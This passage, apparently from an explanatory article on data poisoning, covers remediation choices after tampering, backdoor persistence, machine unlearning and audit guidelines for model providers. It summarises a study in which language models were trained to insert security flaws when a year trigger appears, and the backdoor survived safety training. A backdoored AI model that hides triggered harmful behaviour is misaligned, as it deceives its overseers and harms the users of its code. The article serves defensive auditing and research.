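records. For Dahme's 48 labels among 9,600 clips, that is about 196 clips into the first pass. For 250 documents among 260 million, it is about a million documents, or 0.4% of the run. If that run lasts 30 days and saves the model every six hours, there is only a 12% chance that even the first saved version is clean.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The change came during the run, and a model checkpoint predates the first reading of it | Roll back and continue on the repaired data |
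| The change came before the run, and the team can afford to repeat it | Retrain from the start |
| Retraining has to wait, but the team knows which records were false | Test for the suspected behaviour, and keep the model out of uses where that behaviour could do harm |
| Nobody knows which records changed | Withdraw the model and retrain on data that matches the last good root |
| The change was harmless, such as recompression | Keep the model and record the finding |

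The electricity company's fault detector trains in three hours, so retraining it takes less effort than debating whether to. The decision is harder for models that cost millions to train.

Testing is much more informative when the audit has found the poisoned records, because the team then knows what to look for. If the false labels were all on trucks, the team tests the model on new photographs of trucks. If the poisoned documents shared a strange phrase, it compares the model's answers with and without the phrase. Without the records, the team has to guess which of many possible behaviours the attacker wanted, so a test that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model is unaffected.

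### Can later training remove it?

A team that can't afford to retrain the model may hope to repair it instead. The simplest method is further training on clean data, but experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues give little reason to rely on it.

The best-known study of whether safety training removes backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. They then applied the usual methods of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The backdoor survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which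 made the bad behaviour harder to find. However, the researchers had deliberately made the backdoors persistent, so an ordinary poisoning attack might leave a less persistent one.

Machine unlearning aims at the effect of particular records. If W is a model trained on dataset D, and S is the set of records to remove, the unlearning procedure U should give nearly the same model as training again without S:

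U(W, S) ≈ Train(D without S)

One common method continues training in reverse on S to raise the model's error on those records. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested a range of practical methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods did not remove the effects of the poison, even with ample computing. Some of them had done well on the usual privacy tests, which check whether an outsider can tell that a record was in the training data, so a model can pass those tests and still misbehave.

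*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes an exact method. The team divides its data into, for example, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote. To remove a record, it retrains only the model that used it. This saves 90% of the retraining for one record, but 48 records at random positions will very likely affect all ten parts, since the chance that any given part contains none of them is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%.

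All of these methods, including full retraining, depend on the audit finding the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and colleagues gave each method only some of the manipulated records. Most methods, as well as retraining without the known bad records, were effective only when most of the bad records had been identified. If an audit finds 200 of the 250 documents in an attack like Souly and colleagues', retraining without them would probably be enough. If it finds only 60, the company could pay for a second training run and get the same backdoor.

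Retraining on data that matches the last good root avoids this problem, because the team doesn't have to identify every false record since then. For an important model, this is worth losing a few weeks of new data.

### What auditors ask of model providers

Published frameworks address much of this, but mostly as policies a company should have. One of the most detailed is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026), which describes what auditors should look for in companies that train models.

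| Matter | What the auditor should verify | What a failed check would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to data | The company logs changes and keeps versions of its datasets | A comparison with roots held outside the company |
| Provenance | Records cover every transformation of the training data | Replaying or reviewing the changes since the last good root |
| Poisoning | The incident plan covers detection, investigation and remediation | A way to judge changes with valid signatures |
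| Keys | An audit follows any security event, and people outside the training team carry it out | A review of everything the suspect keys signed |
| Repair | The company fixes the model, the data or the infrastructure as needed, then tests the model again | A choice between rolling back, retraining and testing |

The rule on keys is stricter than anything in the agencies' document, which doesn't recommend or require independent auditors. The requirement to retest a repaired model, under attack where relevant, is also a useful addition.

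The data integrity control is the weakest part. It lists eight things to verify, including access controls, version control, staff training and automated monitoring, but not hashes, signatures or comparison with an earlier copy. It counts encryption as a protection against tampering, but encryption mainly stops outsiders from reading the data. An intruder using an authorised account can alter encrypted records as easily as any others. A company could satisfy all eight points and still be unable to show that an image's label is the one its annotator entered.

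The alliance also asks for backups in geographically separate places. Distance protects them from fire and flood, but one administrator's password may give access to both sites. For an audit after an intrusion, separate credentials for the backup matter more than distance.

In the guidelines, tracing affected models is mainly a privacy matter. Auditors should verify that a company can identify every model that may contain a given person's data, so that it can answer a deletion request. The same search would find every model trained on a poisoned record. An auditor can test both uses at once by picking a few records at random and asking the company to name the models trained on them and provide the run records as proof.
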